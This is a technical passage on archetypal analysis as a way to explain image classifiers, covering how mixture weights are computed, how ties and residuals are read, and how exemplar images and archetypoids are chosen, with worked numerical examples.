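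Two observations led to the hypothesis. First, the researchers extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2 with the archetypal sparse autoencoder that Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, and found the concept vectors more alike than they would be if the network spread them out to avoid interference. Second, the patch tokens within single images varied smoothly between a few extreme points, even after the researchers removed the information about each patch's position. DINOv2's training may be the cause, since it assigns tokens in varying proportions to large sets of learned prototypes.

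The theoretical argument concerns attention, the operation through which tokens in a transformer exchange information. It has four steps:

1. An attention head computes a vector, called a value, for each token.
2. It outputs a mixture of these values, which lies in their convex hull.
3. A linear map then transforms the output. It moves the corners of the hull but leaves the weights as they were.
4. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of the transformed hulls.

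This argument is valid for the output of attention, but it isn't enough to justify an archetype explanation. Archetypal analysis uses the same archetypes for all images, but the corners here are the values of the tokens in one image, so they change from image to image. A transformer also adds the attention output to the incoming token and passes the result through a feedforward network, whose nonlinear steps do not preserve mixtures.

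Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ImageNet tokens from the last layer. They first measured how far different paths between two tokens strayed from the data. Straight lines soon left the data, while paths that went from neighbour to neighbour stayed close, as expected, since they pass through real tokens. The researchers consider this consistent with movement along the faces of several polytopes. But a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so if the tokens filled it, straight lines between them would stay within the data. The result fits the hypothesis only if the tokens occupy a small part of the sum, for instance because different tokens draw on different groups. It also suggests that ordinary archetypal analysis, which depends on straight lines, may not suit this layer.

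In another test, about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as a sparse autoencoder did. This is impressive in 768 dimensions, where a few points rarely enclose others. However, the archetypes had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to each image separately, while a sparse autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Finally, the archetypes' weights fell into clusters that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts if the archetypes form groups.

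The researchers say these results are compatible with the proposal but don't prove it, and they call it a working hypothesis. All the evidence comes from one network, which is not a classifier. They also prove that the groups cannot in general be recovered from the layer's output alone, because the same set can be written as a Minkowski sum in many ways. For example, a rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, but also of two shorter horizontal segments and a vertical one. Finding the right groups would require other information, such as the output of each attention head.

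If the hypothesis is correct, a single small polytope will often describe the layer poorly. For example, groups of four, three and two archetypes contain nine archetypes in total, but their sum can have 24 corners, one for each way of combining one archetype from each group. An analyst who fits ten archetypes would get combinations such as "rabbit, on the left, in the foreground", and many other combinations would have large residuals.

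### Concepts as directions

The more common view, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept such as "striped" is a direction in the layer's space, and a latent representation is a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by a strength. On this view, the network has many more concepts than dimensions, and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

If concepts are directions, their strengths have no upper limit and, like a sparse autoencoder's codes, are not shares of a whole, so an image can become more striped without becoming less furry. In a mixture, increasing one weight must reduce another. Suppose "striped" adds (5, 0) to the latent representation and "furry" adds (0, 5). Images with neither, one or both of these features lie at the corners of a square, and a triangle of three archetypes has to miss part of it. With ten independent features there are 1,024 corners.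 Steering (deliberately changing a latent representation) should also work differently. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, the effect of moving towards an archetype is greatest at the archetype itself, and moving further leaves the range of real data. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering along a direction stops working when it is pushed too far.

Sparse autoencoders assume the linear view. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the concepts these autoencoders learn are understandable, as that view implies. They trained autoencoders on patch vectors from three vision networks, including DINOv2, and adapted a score from research on language models. A captioning model describes each patch, and a language model uses the captions and one learned concept's activations to generate a proposed description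 of the concept. A language model then uses this description to predict the concept's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the researchers validated it in a user study.

They found that the standard measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the similarity between concept vectors, correlated neither with one another nor with this score. They conclude that having many sparse, nearly perpendicular directions is at most necessary for the hypothesis and does not show that people can understand the concepts. This result weakens a common argument for the linear view, but it does not support mixtures, because they did not measure whether the data lie in polytopes. Likewise, short residuals and a well-filled polytope would not show that a person can understand the archetypes at its corners.

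### Learning a space where mixtures fit

When a layer fails the checks, one response is to transform its data so that mixtures suit them. AAnet, introduced by van Dijk and colleagues, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The compressed layer has K − 1 nodes, each holding one weight, and the last weight is one minus the sum of the others. Training penalizes negative node values and node sums above one, so each input becomes a set of simplex coordinates. An archetype has a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the rest, and the second half of the network turns these weights back into data.

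AAnet was the only method that consistently found the corners of the triangle on the strongly curved spheres. On 15,000 images of simple shapes with varying position and proportions, it recovered the true mixtures best overall, outperforming the runner-up, ordinary archetypal analysis on a hidden layer of an autoencoder, by 80% on average. An archetype explanation of a classifier also uses a layer as it is, and the hidden layer of a trained network is evidently not always straight enough for that.

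Deep archetypal analysis, which Keller and colleagues developed independently, uses a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its compressed representations. The positions of archetypes in a learned space are arbitrary, so the method fixes them in advance at the corners of a simplex (a triangle for K = 3, a tetrahedron for K = 4) and trains the network to arrange the data inside. The network can also learn to predict additional information, such as labels, and doing so influences the archetypes it finds.

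This design ties the size of the space to the number of archetypes, since a simplex with K corners has K − 1 dimensions. Wieser, Siegismund and Steigele (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Archetypal Analysis for Phenotype Discovery in High Content Imaging*, found this too restrictive for microscope images of cells in drug screening. Representing these images often takes many more dimensions than there are archetypes, and compressing them into K − 1 gave weak representations and ambiguous archetypes. They replaced the simplex with the surface of a sphere with radius 1 and learned the archetypes as a dictionary. They report better results than earlier deep methods on two industrial data sets and a synthetic version of MNIST. However, a position on a sphere does not by itself give shares that sum to one.

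Diepeveen and Needell (2026), in *Riemannian Archetypal Analysis*, object that neural extensions often weaken the geometric meaning of archetypes and of the paths between them. Their method learns a curved geometry for the data and replaces straight lines with geodesics, the shortest paths in that geometry. For example, suppose the data form a quarter of the ring, with archetypes at (10, 0) and (0, 10). The straight midpoint is (5, 5), about 2.9 from the nearest image. Converting to angle and radius straightens the arc, and the midpoint in those coordinates converts back to about (7.1, 7.1), which lies on the arc. The method approximates each data point by the closest mixture formed in the learned geometry. In tests on synthetic data and MNIST, it produced meaningful geodesics and removed noise, but the learned geometry is generally not the best possible, and the optimization still has limitations.

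### What a new space leaves unexplained

Alcacer and colleagues recommend AAnet and deep archetypal analysis for learning a nonlinear representation together with its archetypes. A classifier already has a representation, and that representation is what needs explaining. An autoencoder trained on the pixels contains no information about the classifier, so it would give an image the same mixture weights for two classifiers that disagree about that image.

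Training the autoencoder on the layer's latent representations restores a connection to the layer, but the mixture weights then also depend on the new network. Keller and colleagues warn that a flexible network can learn many different representations of the same data, and that the result may be meaningless without more information to guide it. In later work, they found different archetypes for the same molecules depending on whether the network also learned to predict heat capacity or band gap energy. A good fit in such a space therefore reveals little about the geometry of the original layer, because training arranged the data to fit.

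Curved mixtures also lose the simple relation between weights and class scores. Suppose a class score is the sum of the two entries of the latent representation. Both archetypes of the quarter ring score 10, and so does their straight midpoint, because the score is linear. The curved midpoint scores 14.1, which a reader could not work out from the weights of 0.5 and the archetypes' scores.

An analyst who wants to explain the original layer can leave its space unchanged and describe it with several archetypal analyses instead of one. Van Dijk and colleagues note that clustered data call for a separate analysis of each cluster. Splitting the data can also help when the layer is curved, because a small part of a curve is nearly straight. However, the reader then has more archetypes and exemplars to study.

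## Computing the coordinates of one image

Once an analyst has archetypes that suit the layer, explaining a new image takes only a small calculation. The analyst records the image's vector at the same layer and applies the same pooling and scaling as before. If the analyst standardized the columns, they must reuse the means and spreads of the original collection, because new ones would shift the image relative to the archetypes.

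Because the archetypes stay fixed from this point on, an image's weights do not depend on which other images the analyst explains, and a computer can process thousands of images in parallel.

### The closest mixture

Write z for the latent representation of the new image and a₁, …, a_K for the archetypes. The task is to find the weights s₁, …, s_K that

minimize ‖z − Σₖ sₖ aₖ‖²

subject to two conditions: no weight is negative, and the weights sum to one.

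In the Polytopal Neural Network, Wedenborg and colleagues expand the square to simplify the calculation:

‖z − Σₖ sₖ aₖ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 Σₖ sₖ (aₖ · z) + Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ (aⱼ · aₖ)

The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The first term does not depend on the weights, and the products aⱼ · aₖ are the same for every image. With ten archetypes in a layer of 512 dimensions, the solver needs only ten new numbers for each image and one 10 × 10 table shared by all images.

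Finding the weights whose mixture is closest to z is a convex problem, unlike extracting the archetypes. This is because averaging two sets of weights gives the point halfway between their mixtures, and the squared distance from z to that point is never more than the average of the squared distances from z to the two mixtures. If two different mixtures were equally close to z, the halfway point would be closer than either. Every image therefore has exactly one closest mixture and one residual, although more than one set of weights may produce that mixture.

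### What a zero weight means

Let r be the residual, z − Σₖ sₖ aₖ. Moving a little weight from archetype q to archetype p shifts the mixture in the direction a_p − a_q. This brings it closer to the image if r · a_p is greater than r · a_q. At the solution, no such move can help, so for some number λ,

r · aₖ = λ for every archetype with a positive weight

r · aₖ ≤ λ for every archetype with a zero weight

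Because the problem is convex, any permitted weights that meet these conditions are optimal. The analyst can therefore check any solver's output by testing whether it meets the conditions.

The conditions can also be pictured geometrically, using a triangle of archetypes. When an image lies outside the triangle, its closest mixture is on a side or at a corner, and the residual points straight out from there. Archetypes that do not belong to that side or corner get a weight of zero, which means that adding some of them would bring the mixture no closer to the image. The image may still contain what their exemplars show, such as reeds for a reed-bed archetype.

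Chen and colleagues expect most of an image's weights to be zero, but Wedenborg and Mørup (2025), in *Archetypal Analysis for Binary Data*, describe the weights as typically dense, meaning mostly positive. The difference may arise because Wedenborg and Mørup are considering a small number of archetypes. An analyst can check which description fits a given image by counting its zero weights.

### Updating two weights at a time

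Wedenborg and Mørup compute the weights with sequential minimal optimization, a method that originated with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Changing one weight alone would break the rule that the weights sum to one, so the smallest possible change involves two. The method starts from any permitted weights and repeats three steps:

1. Choose two archetypes, p and q, and leave all the other weights alone.
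2. Compute δ = r · (a_p − a_q) / ‖a_p − a_q‖².
3. Move δ of weight from q to p, or from p to q if δ is negative. If the archetype losing weight has less than this, move all it has. Then recompute the residual.

The squared error is a parabola in the amount of weight moved, with its lowest point at δ, so the formula gives the best possible move. If there is too little weight to reach δ, the best choice is to move all of it, because the error keeps falling until δ. Wedenborg and Mørup express the step as the share of the pair's combined weight that goes to one archetype, but the result is the same.

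If no pair of archetypes allows an improvement, the weights are optimal. In that case, every archetype with positive weight has the maximum dot product with the residual, which is the condition for an optimum.

Wedenborg and Mørup compared the updates with an exact solver and found that K² updates were enough to reach the optimum for every K they tried. For ten archetypes, that is 100 updates, or just over two passes through the 45 pairs. Their experiments don't guarantee this in general, and archetypes that lie close to a common line or plane could require more passes. Wedenborg and Mørup consider the method especially suitable for up to about 50 archetypes. The active-set method also gives an exact answer, but Wedenborg and colleagues estimate that it takes up to on the order of K³ operations per image, compared with K² for a pass through the pairs.

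In SimplEx, Crabbé and colleagues use gradient descent to adjust a list of unrestricted numbers, which a softmax turns into positive weights that sum to one. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so weights that should be zero only get close. When even the pair updates are too slow, a small network can learn to predict the weights, as in the Polytopal Neural Network.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are three archetypes, a₁ = (0, 0), a₂ = (4, 0) and a₃ = (0, 4), and that an image has the latent representation (1, 2). Only a₂ contributes to the first coordinate, so 4s₂ = 1 and s₂ = 0.25. Only a₃ contributes to the second, so 4s₃ = 2 and s₃ = 0.5. The remaining 0.25 goes to a₁. All three weights are permitted, and the mixture equals the image:

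0.25 · (0, 0) + 0.25 · (4, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 4) = (1, 2)

A second image is at (3, 3). The same calculation gives 0.75 for both s₂ and s₃, which leaves −0.5 for s₁. The negative weight means the image lies outside the triangle, so the analyst has to find the closest mixture instead. The table shows the pair updates, which start with all the weight on the first archetype.

| Update | δ | Weights afterwards | Mixture | Length of residual |
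|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4.24 |
| From a₁ to a₂ | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| From a₁ to a₃ | 0.75, but only 0.25 is available | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| From a₂ to a₃ | 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 2) | 1.41 |

The closest mixture is (2, 2), halfway along the sloping side, with weights 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The residual is (1, 1), with length √2, or about 1.41. The residual's dot product is 4 with both a₂ and a₃, and 0 with a₁. The weights are optimal because the two archetypes with positive weights have the same dot product and the third has a smaller one.

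Setting the negative weight to zero and rescaling the other two would have given the same answer here only because the example is symmetrical. For an image at (4, 2), that shortcut gives weights of 0, 0.67 and 0.33 instead of the correct 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

The example also shows an error in Chen and colleagues' pseudocode for the active-set method. The printed stopping test checks whether r · aₖ is below zero for every archetype outside the active set, but it should compare these values with λ, which is 4 here. For the image at (3, 3), the value for a₁ is exactly 0, so the printed test fails at the optimum. The method would then keep adding a₁ and dropping it as unusable, and never stop.

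### When several explanations fit equally well

Now add a fourth archetype at (4, 4), so that the triangle becomes a square. An image at (2, 2) lies at the centre, where the two diagonals cross. It is half the first archetype and half the fourth, but also half the second and half the third:

(2, 2) = 0.5 · (0, 0) + 0.5 · (4, 4) = 0.5 · (4, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 4)

Suppose the exemplars of the four archetypes show storks, gulls, reed beds and fishing boats, in that order. One explanation describes the image as half stork and half fishing boat, and the other as half gull and half reed bed. The two explanations share no exemplars, but both have a residual of zero, as does a mixture with weights of 0.25 on all four archetypes.

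The explanation can depend on the order of the pair updates. If all the weight starts on the first archetype and the first update pairs it with the fourth, the method finds storks and fishing boats and stops. If the updates instead pair the first archetype with the second and then with the third, the method finds gulls and reed beds. Wedenborg and colleagues go through the pairs in random order, so with archetypes like these, two runs on the same image could give different explanations.

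Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if the archetypes are affinely independent. This means that no archetype is a weighted sum of the others with weights that sum to one, where negative weights are allowed. In symbols, the only numbers λ₁, …, λ_K that satisfy

Σₖ λₖ aₖ = 0 and Σₖ λₖ = 0

are all zero. The proof is short. If two sets of weights gave the same mixture, the differences between them would satisfy both equations, so the differences would all have to be zero. The square fails the test because a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄ = 0.

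This condition limits the number of archetypes to M + 1, since no more points than that can be affinely independent in M dimensions. *Prototypal Analysis and Prototypal Regression* (2017) gives a different rule of thumb, that the weights typically stop being unique when K exceeds the number of corners of the data's convex hull. This rule can miss ties. If the data fill the square, their hull has four corners, but four archetypes are already too many for the weights to be unique. Wedenborg and colleagues prove uniqueness under a stricter condition that requires K to be no larger than M. The triangle in the worked example does not meet that condition, but its weights are still unique.

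Wedenborg and colleagues' largest networks for ImageNet use 256 archetypes in 256 dimensions, just within the limit. But even then, one archetype can be a combination of the others, for instance when four archetypes in a layer of hundreds of dimensions lie in a plane.

### Detecting and handling ties

To check whether the archetypes are affinely independent, the analyst subtracts one of them from all the others and computes the singular values of the resulting K − 1 vectors. Singular values measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of its main directions. If any singular value is zero, the archetypes are not affinely independent.

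A very small singular value is also a warning that a slight change in an image's coordinates can greatly change its weights. Suppose that a third dimension raises the fourth archetype slightly, to (4, 4, 0.1), while the other three stay at height zero. The archetypes are now affinely independent, so every image has unique weights. But an image at (2, 2, 0) is half gull and half reed bed, while one at (2, 2, 0.05) is half stork and half fishing boat. These images are only 0.05 apart, in a square with sides of length 4. The smallest singular value is about 0.06, and the largest is about 6.9. A simpler test is to add a little noise to z and see whether the weights change substantially.

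Not every image is affected equally. With the four archetypes of the flat square, an image at (4, 2) lies on the side between the second and the fourth, and its only possible weights are 0.5 on each of those two. For the image at (1, 2), the weights can vary within limits. The analyst can find the limits by computing the smallest and largest value of each weight that still gives the same mixture:

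| Archetype | Smallest weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Storks | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gulls | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reed beds | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fishing boats | 0 | 0.25 |

Here, every possible explanation includes at least 25% storks and 25% reed beds, while gulls and fishing boats are optional. Reporting these ranges is the most honest way to present a tie, but it makes the explanation harder to read.

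If each image must have a single set of weights, the analyst can remove an archetype or add a rule for choosing among the solutions. Removing the fourth archetype restores the triangle and makes the weights unique, but the image at (3, 3) has a residual again.

Alcacer and colleagues recommend regularization, which means adding a term to the objective that favours some solutions over others. In *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data*, Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup (2026) add a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights when they build archetypes from data points, to keep the calculation stable. The same term would break ties between sets of weights for an image by favouring the most even one. For the image at (2, 2), that is a weight of 0.25 on each archetype. The result would no longer depend on the order of the updates, but the reader would have to study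 all four sets of exemplars. The term must also stay small, or it will pull the mixture away from the image.

Favouring explanations with few archetypes is harder because the usual penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is always one and so has no effect. Crabbé and colleagues instead choose how many of the largest weights to exempt and penalize the rest. This would not settle which of the two shorter explanations to use for the image at (2, 2), because both use two archetypes.

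### Reading the weights

The weights give the position of the closest mixture relative to the archetypes. In a triangle, an archetype's weight is the mixture's height above the opposite side, as a fraction of the archetype's height above that side. The image at (1, 2) has a weight of 0.5 on a₃ because it is half as high above the bottom side as a₃, the top corner.

The weights don't measure how close an image is to each archetype. The image at (1, 2) is about 2.2 from both a₁ and a₃, but its weights on them are 0.25 and 0.5. Its weight on a₂ is also 0.25, although a₂ is about 3.6 away. A reader who wants to know which archetype is closest therefore needs the distances as well.

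The reading that Alcacer and colleagues allow, as the probability of membership in an archetype, is also misleading. A probability of 0.5 would mean that we are unsure which archetype the image belongs to and that more evidence could settle it. But the position (1, 2) is certain, and an image halfway between storks and reed beds may well show both.

A weight of 0.5 on a₃ also doesn't mean that a₃ causes half of the latent representation or half of the prediction. An archetype's weight depends on which other archetypes are available. If the analyst deletes a₃ and solves the problem again, the image at (1, 2) gets weights of 0.75 on a₁ and 0.25 on a₂. All of the deleted weight goes to a₁, even though a₁ and a₂ had equal weights before.

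The trade-off between weights also complicates comparisons. An image at (1, 1) has weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while an image at (1, 2) has weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first archetype stands for storks and the third for reed beds, a reader might conclude that the second image contains less stork. It may contain just as much stork and more reeds, so it is better to compare all the weights of two images together.

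Wedenborg and colleagues prove that, under their condition for uniqueness, the weights change continuously with the image. But the weights can still change very steeply, as in the near-tie.

### Reading the residual

In the triangle, an image at (10, 10) has the same weights as the one at (3, 3), but its residual is eight times as long. An image can even have a weight of 1 on an archetype without resembling it. An image at (9, 1) has all its weight on a₂, the nearest corner, but is about 5.1 away from that corner. The image at (1, 2) is closer to a₂, but its weight on a₂ is only 0.25.

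To interpret a residual length of 5.1, the analyst needs other residuals to compare it with. The analyst can compute the residuals of several thousand ordinary images that were not used to extract the archetypes, and report where the new image ranks among them. If its residual is longer than 99% of the others, the archetypes describe this image unusually badly, and the reader should not rely on its weights. If most images have residuals about as long, the problem is with the archetypes as a whole.

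It also helps to split the residual into two parts. Suppose the three archetypes lie in a plane at height zero and an image is at (3, 3, 2). The residual is (1, 1, 2), with a length of about 2.4. The part within the plane, (1, 1, 0), means the image is more extreme than any mixture of the archetypes. The part perpendicular to the plane, (0, 0, 2), is variation that these archetypes cannot express, even with negative weights. If many images have perpendicular parts that point the same way, an archetype is probably missing.

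A long residual can also be a sign that the image is unlike those the classifier learned from. Crabbé and colleagues tested this with medical records instead of images. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer among American patients, and used a set of American patients as examples. They then ranked 100 other American patients and 100 British ones by the length of their residuals. The British patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. The ranking picked them out more reliably than methods based on nearest neighbours did, though not perfectly, because some of the American patients resembled British ones. The researchers advise doctors to be more sceptical of predictions for patients with long residuals.

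The result may not carry over fully to archetypes. A large set of real patients can cover most of the variation in the training data, so a patient far outside the set's convex hull is probably unusual. Ten archetypes leave out much more of the variation, so an ordinary image from a rare class may have a long residual. To distinguish such an image from an unusual one, the analyst can measure its distance to its nearest neighbours in the original collection. An image with a long residual and many close neighbours is ordinary but poorly covered by the archetypes.

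An unfamiliar image can also have a short residual. The network may give an unfamiliar object nearly the same latent representation as a familiar one, or the image may fall in a part of the polytope that contains no data, such as the middle of a ring of points. Whether the residual affects the predicted class depends on its direction and on the classifier's last layer, not on its length alone.

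## Choosing real images to illustrate each archetype

An image's weights mean little to readers who cannot see what the archetypes stand for, but an archetype is usually a blend that no single image matches exactly. Chen and colleagues computed 256 archetypes from 36,600 photographs found by searching Flickr for "Paris". The vectors they used cannot be displayed as pictures, so they illustrated each archetype with a few of the photographs.

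Even an archetype that blends few images can be far from all of them. If m images all lie at a distance d from one another and the archetype is their equal blend, its distance from each image is

d · √((m − 1) / (2m))

Each image is 0.5d from the archetype when there are two images and about 0.61d when there are four, where d is the distance between any two of the images. An exemplar therefore only approximates the archetype, and the rule for choosing it affects how closely.

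### Three selection rules

Vinué, Epifanio and Alemany (2015), in *Archetypoids*, describe three rules for matching an archetype to real data points. For archetype k at aₖ, the analyst can choose:

- the nearest images, which have the smallest distance ‖xₙ − aₖ‖ between their latent representation xₙ and the archetype;
- the images with the largest weight sₙₖ on the archetype;
- the images with the largest contribution to the archetype, which are the largest entries cₖₙ in its row of the matrix C.

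In their Polytopal Neural Network paper, Wedenborg and colleagues show the images nearest to the pathology archetypes. For FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images, they instead show the four training images with the largest weight on each archetype.

The rules can select entirely different images. Suppose the archetypes are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the one at (10, 0) is a blend of 60% of a flamingo photograph at (10, 4) and 40% of a wooden pier photograph at (10, −6). A stork photograph at (9, 0) is not part of the blend.

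| Image | Distance from archetype | Weight on archetype | Contribution to archetype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stork at (9, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flamingo at (10, 4) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pier at (10, −6) | 6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The stork is the nearest image, the pier has the largest weight, and the flamingo contributes most. The pier has a weight of 1 because it lies beyond the corner at (10, 0). Every other image in that region also has a weight of 1, so the weights don't show which one best matches the archetype.

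Weight is a better guide when the residual is short. If an image has residual r and weight s on an archetype, and D is the distance from that archetype to the furthest other one, then

distance from archetype ≤ ‖r‖ + (1 − s) · D

An image with a large weight and a short residual is therefore close to the archetype. An analyst ranking images by weight should first discard those with long residuals, which would remove the pier.

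Vinué and colleagues found that different criteria for choosing an example can pick different ones in real data. They took a 1971 study in which 18 students rated how similar 12 nations were, converted the ratings into positions on a plane, and computed four archetypes. One archetype fell between China and Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia was nearest to it, but China had the largest weight on it and made the largest contribution to it.

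The nearest images are usually the best default for explaining a classifier, because they are the real images that the network represents most like the archetype. The contributors instead show what the archetype consists of. Showing all of them with their proportions specifies the archetype exactly, but the reader has to imagine the mixture. Wynen and colleagues, who computed archetypes of painting style, display the paintings that contribute most, each with its proportion. The strongest contributors usually had something visible in common, such as brushwork or colours, while the smaller ones were often harder to interpret.

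### Archetypoids

The mismatch disappears if every archetype has to be a real data point, because a weight of 0.6 then refers to one particular photograph. Vinué and colleagues call such a point an archetypoid. In the optimization problem, each row of C must now contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the weights in S can still be any proportions.

This restriction makes the problem combinatorial. There are about 17 million ways to choose three data points out of 470, and Vinué and colleagues needed 20 days on one computer to find the best three among 470 women's body shapes. Their faster algorithm found the same three in a few minutes:

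1. Choose a starting set with one of the three selection rules or with FurthestSum.
2. Try replacing each archetypoid with each of the other data points. For every swap, recompute all the weights and the error.
3. Keep the swap that gives the lowest error, and repeat until no swap helps.

The algorithm doesn't guarantee the best solution, and it is slow for large image collections. With 10,000 images and ten archetypoids, one pass tries about 100,000 swaps, and each swap means recomputing the weights of all 10,000 images. Alcacer and colleagues describe a faster alternative, simplex volume maximization, which adds real data points one at a time to maximize the polytope's volume. Vinué and colleagues consider this method a reasonable approximation for very large data sets, but it never replaces a point once chosen.

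Their study of aircraft cockpits shows how much can depend on the choice of real examples. They took six body measurements of 2,420 members of the United States Air Force, removed the most unusual people and computed three archetypes. They then replaced the archetypes with real people and measured the error again, using the largest singular value of the residual matrix. The table gives the increase in error over the original archetypes.

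| Real people in place of the archetypes | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Nearest to each archetype | 47% |
| Largest weight on each archetype | 57% |
| Largest contribution to each archetype | 15% |
| Archetypoids, from four starting sets | 0.03% to 4% |

These increases measure the error from treating an exemplar as the archetype. The people nearest the archetypes were poor substitutes for them here, probably because some were less extreme and so formed a smaller triangle. An analyst can make the same calculation for a classifier's layer, but the results may differ because the layer has hundreds of dimensions instead of six.

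The four starting sets led to 12 different archetypoids, and no person appeared in more than one final set, although the errors were within about 4% of each other. Vinué and colleagues report that archetypoids are very stable when the data change slightly. But the cockpit result shows that quite different examples can fit almost equally well, so readers shouldn't attach much importance to the choice of one photograph over another.

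Archetypoids also don't have to be extreme. Suppose four images lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two more lie inside it at (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0). With K = 2, the best archetypes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the midpoints of two opposite sides, and the total squared error is 4. The best archetypoids are the two interior images, with an error of 4.16. Two opposite corners would give an error of 4.64.

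The other drawback is that a single photograph has many accidental features, such as a boat behind a stork. Blending several stork images averages out the boat, but an archetypoid keeps whatever the network encodes about it. The reader also has only one image from which to guess what the archetypoid represents, so the analyst may still need to add its nearest neighbours.

### Decoding an archetype into a picture

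A decoder, a generative network that turns latent representations back into images, can take an archetype as input and produce a picture of it. The AAnet of van Dijk and colleagues and deep archetypal analysis already include a decoder, but for an ordinary classifier the analyst has to train one separately.

Wynen and colleagues used decoders that other researchers had trained to invert VGG-19, an image classifier. They started from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to match an archetype's style. This produced a texture with the archetype's colours and strokes but no scene. They displayed the texture beside the contributing paintings so that viewers could compare them.

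Decoding can produce an image for any point in the polytope, so an analyst can shift the weights gradually from one archetype to another and watch the image change. A limited set of photographs seldom allows this. The accidental features of a single photograph also don't dominate a decoded image.

A classifier's layer discards much of the image, so a decoder has to fill in what is missing. If the layer does not encode the colour of the sky, the decoder will still produce a sky of some colour, and the reader may mistake it for part of the archetype. Wynen and colleagues note that their decoders do not invert the network perfectly and fail to recover fine details. Archetypes also lie at the edge of the data, where a decoder has few training examples.

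One check is to run the decoded picture through the classifier and measure the distance between its latent representation and the archetype. If that distance is 5 and the stork photograph's is 1, the photograph is the better illustration. A short distance is necessary but not sufficient, because an unrecognizable picture may have almost the same representation at that layer as the archetype.

### Distance, number and source of the exemplars

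Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the natural way to find the nearest images because archetypal analysis minimizes it. Cosine similarity compares only directions from the origin, which can lead to poor choices. In the triangle above, the archetype at (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with an image at (2, 0) and 0.994 with an image at (9, 1). Ranking by cosine similarity would put the image at (2, 0) first, although it is 8 units from the archetype and has a weight of 0.8 on a different archetype.

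The two measures rank images identically if all the latent representations have the same length, as they do after standard layer normalization. The archetype is then shorter than the images' representations, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, so no image matches it exactly. Alcacer and colleagues also describe versions of archetypal analysis for data on a sphere, where comparing directions is more natural.

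The explanation should report the distance from each archetype to each exemplar, along with other distances to compare it to. For example, a distance of 6 is clearly a poor match if archetypes are about 10 apart and most images have a neighbour within 1. Without these numbers, readers would trust the pier as much as the stork, because every archetype has a nearest image, however far away it is.

Distances also help the analyst decide how many exemplars to show. If the five nearest images are at distances of 1, 1.2, 1.3, 4 and 4.4, the analyst should stop after three, because the others illustrate a different part of the space. Showing the same number for every archetype makes the layout tidier, but it means including poor matches for some of them.

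Ten shots of the same stork, taken within a second, could fill every place and provide little more information than one. The analyst can avoid such near-duplicates by going through the images in order of distance and skipping any that nearly match an earlier choice. This comparison should use the pixels or the records of where the images came from, not the latent representations, because two different storks on different continents may have almost the same latent representation. Showing both of those storks is useful because it reveals what the network ignores.

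Exemplars can come from the training images or from images held out of training. Contributors and archetypoids must come from the collection that the analyst used to extract the archetypes, but the nearest images can come from any collection. Training images are a natural choice for showing what the network learned from. Held-out images also help check whether an archetype reflects peculiarities of the training set that new images rarely share. This may be the case if the nearest training image is at a distance of 1 from the archetype and the nearest of equally many held-out images is at 5.

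### What the exemplars have in common

Even when real images match an archetype well in latent space, the reader still has to work out which shared feature matters, because exemplars often have the same colour, background, pose and object. One of Wynen and colleagues' archetypes consisted only of portraits, although the vectors they used were meant to capture style. A viewer cannot tell from the paintings whether that archetype represents a way of painting or the presence of a face. Some of the archetypes that Chen and colleagues found in the Paris photographs captured a common texture or scene layout and had no apparent meaning as objects or places.

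The same doubt applies to exemplars that seem easy to name. Wedenborg and colleagues describe the three FashionMNIST archetypes as upper-body clothing, lower-body clothing and footwear. But in such small pictures, trousers also appear as two bright vertical bars with a dark gap between them, so the exemplars would look the same if the network had encoded only the bars.

More varied exemplars can rule out some interpretations of an archetype. The analyst can take the 50 images nearest the archetype and choose three that differ as much as possible in colour, background and pose. If a heron on a lawn is as close to the archetype as a stork in a marsh, water is not necessary. The chosen images will be slightly further from the archetype on average than the three nearest, and the reported distances will show this.

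The analyst also looks for contrasting images, such as a marsh without birds or a stork in flight, that resemble the exemplars in an obvious way but have a small weight on the archetype. If the empty marsh has a weight of 0.1, the water alone does not produce a large weight. Exemplars of a competing archetype can serve the same purpose. Wedenborg and colleagues place archetypes associated with the predicted class beside those associated with a competing class.

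Neither remedy works if two features always appear together in the collection. If every stork stands in water, no selection of photographs will show which of the two matters. In that case, the analyst can edit an image and recompute its weights. Suppose a stork photograph has a weight of 0.9 on the archetype. If replacing the marsh with a lawn lowers the weight to 0.85, and removing the stork instead lowers it to 0.2, the bird matters much more than the water. The analyst should also check the residuals, because an edited image may be unlike anything in the original collection.

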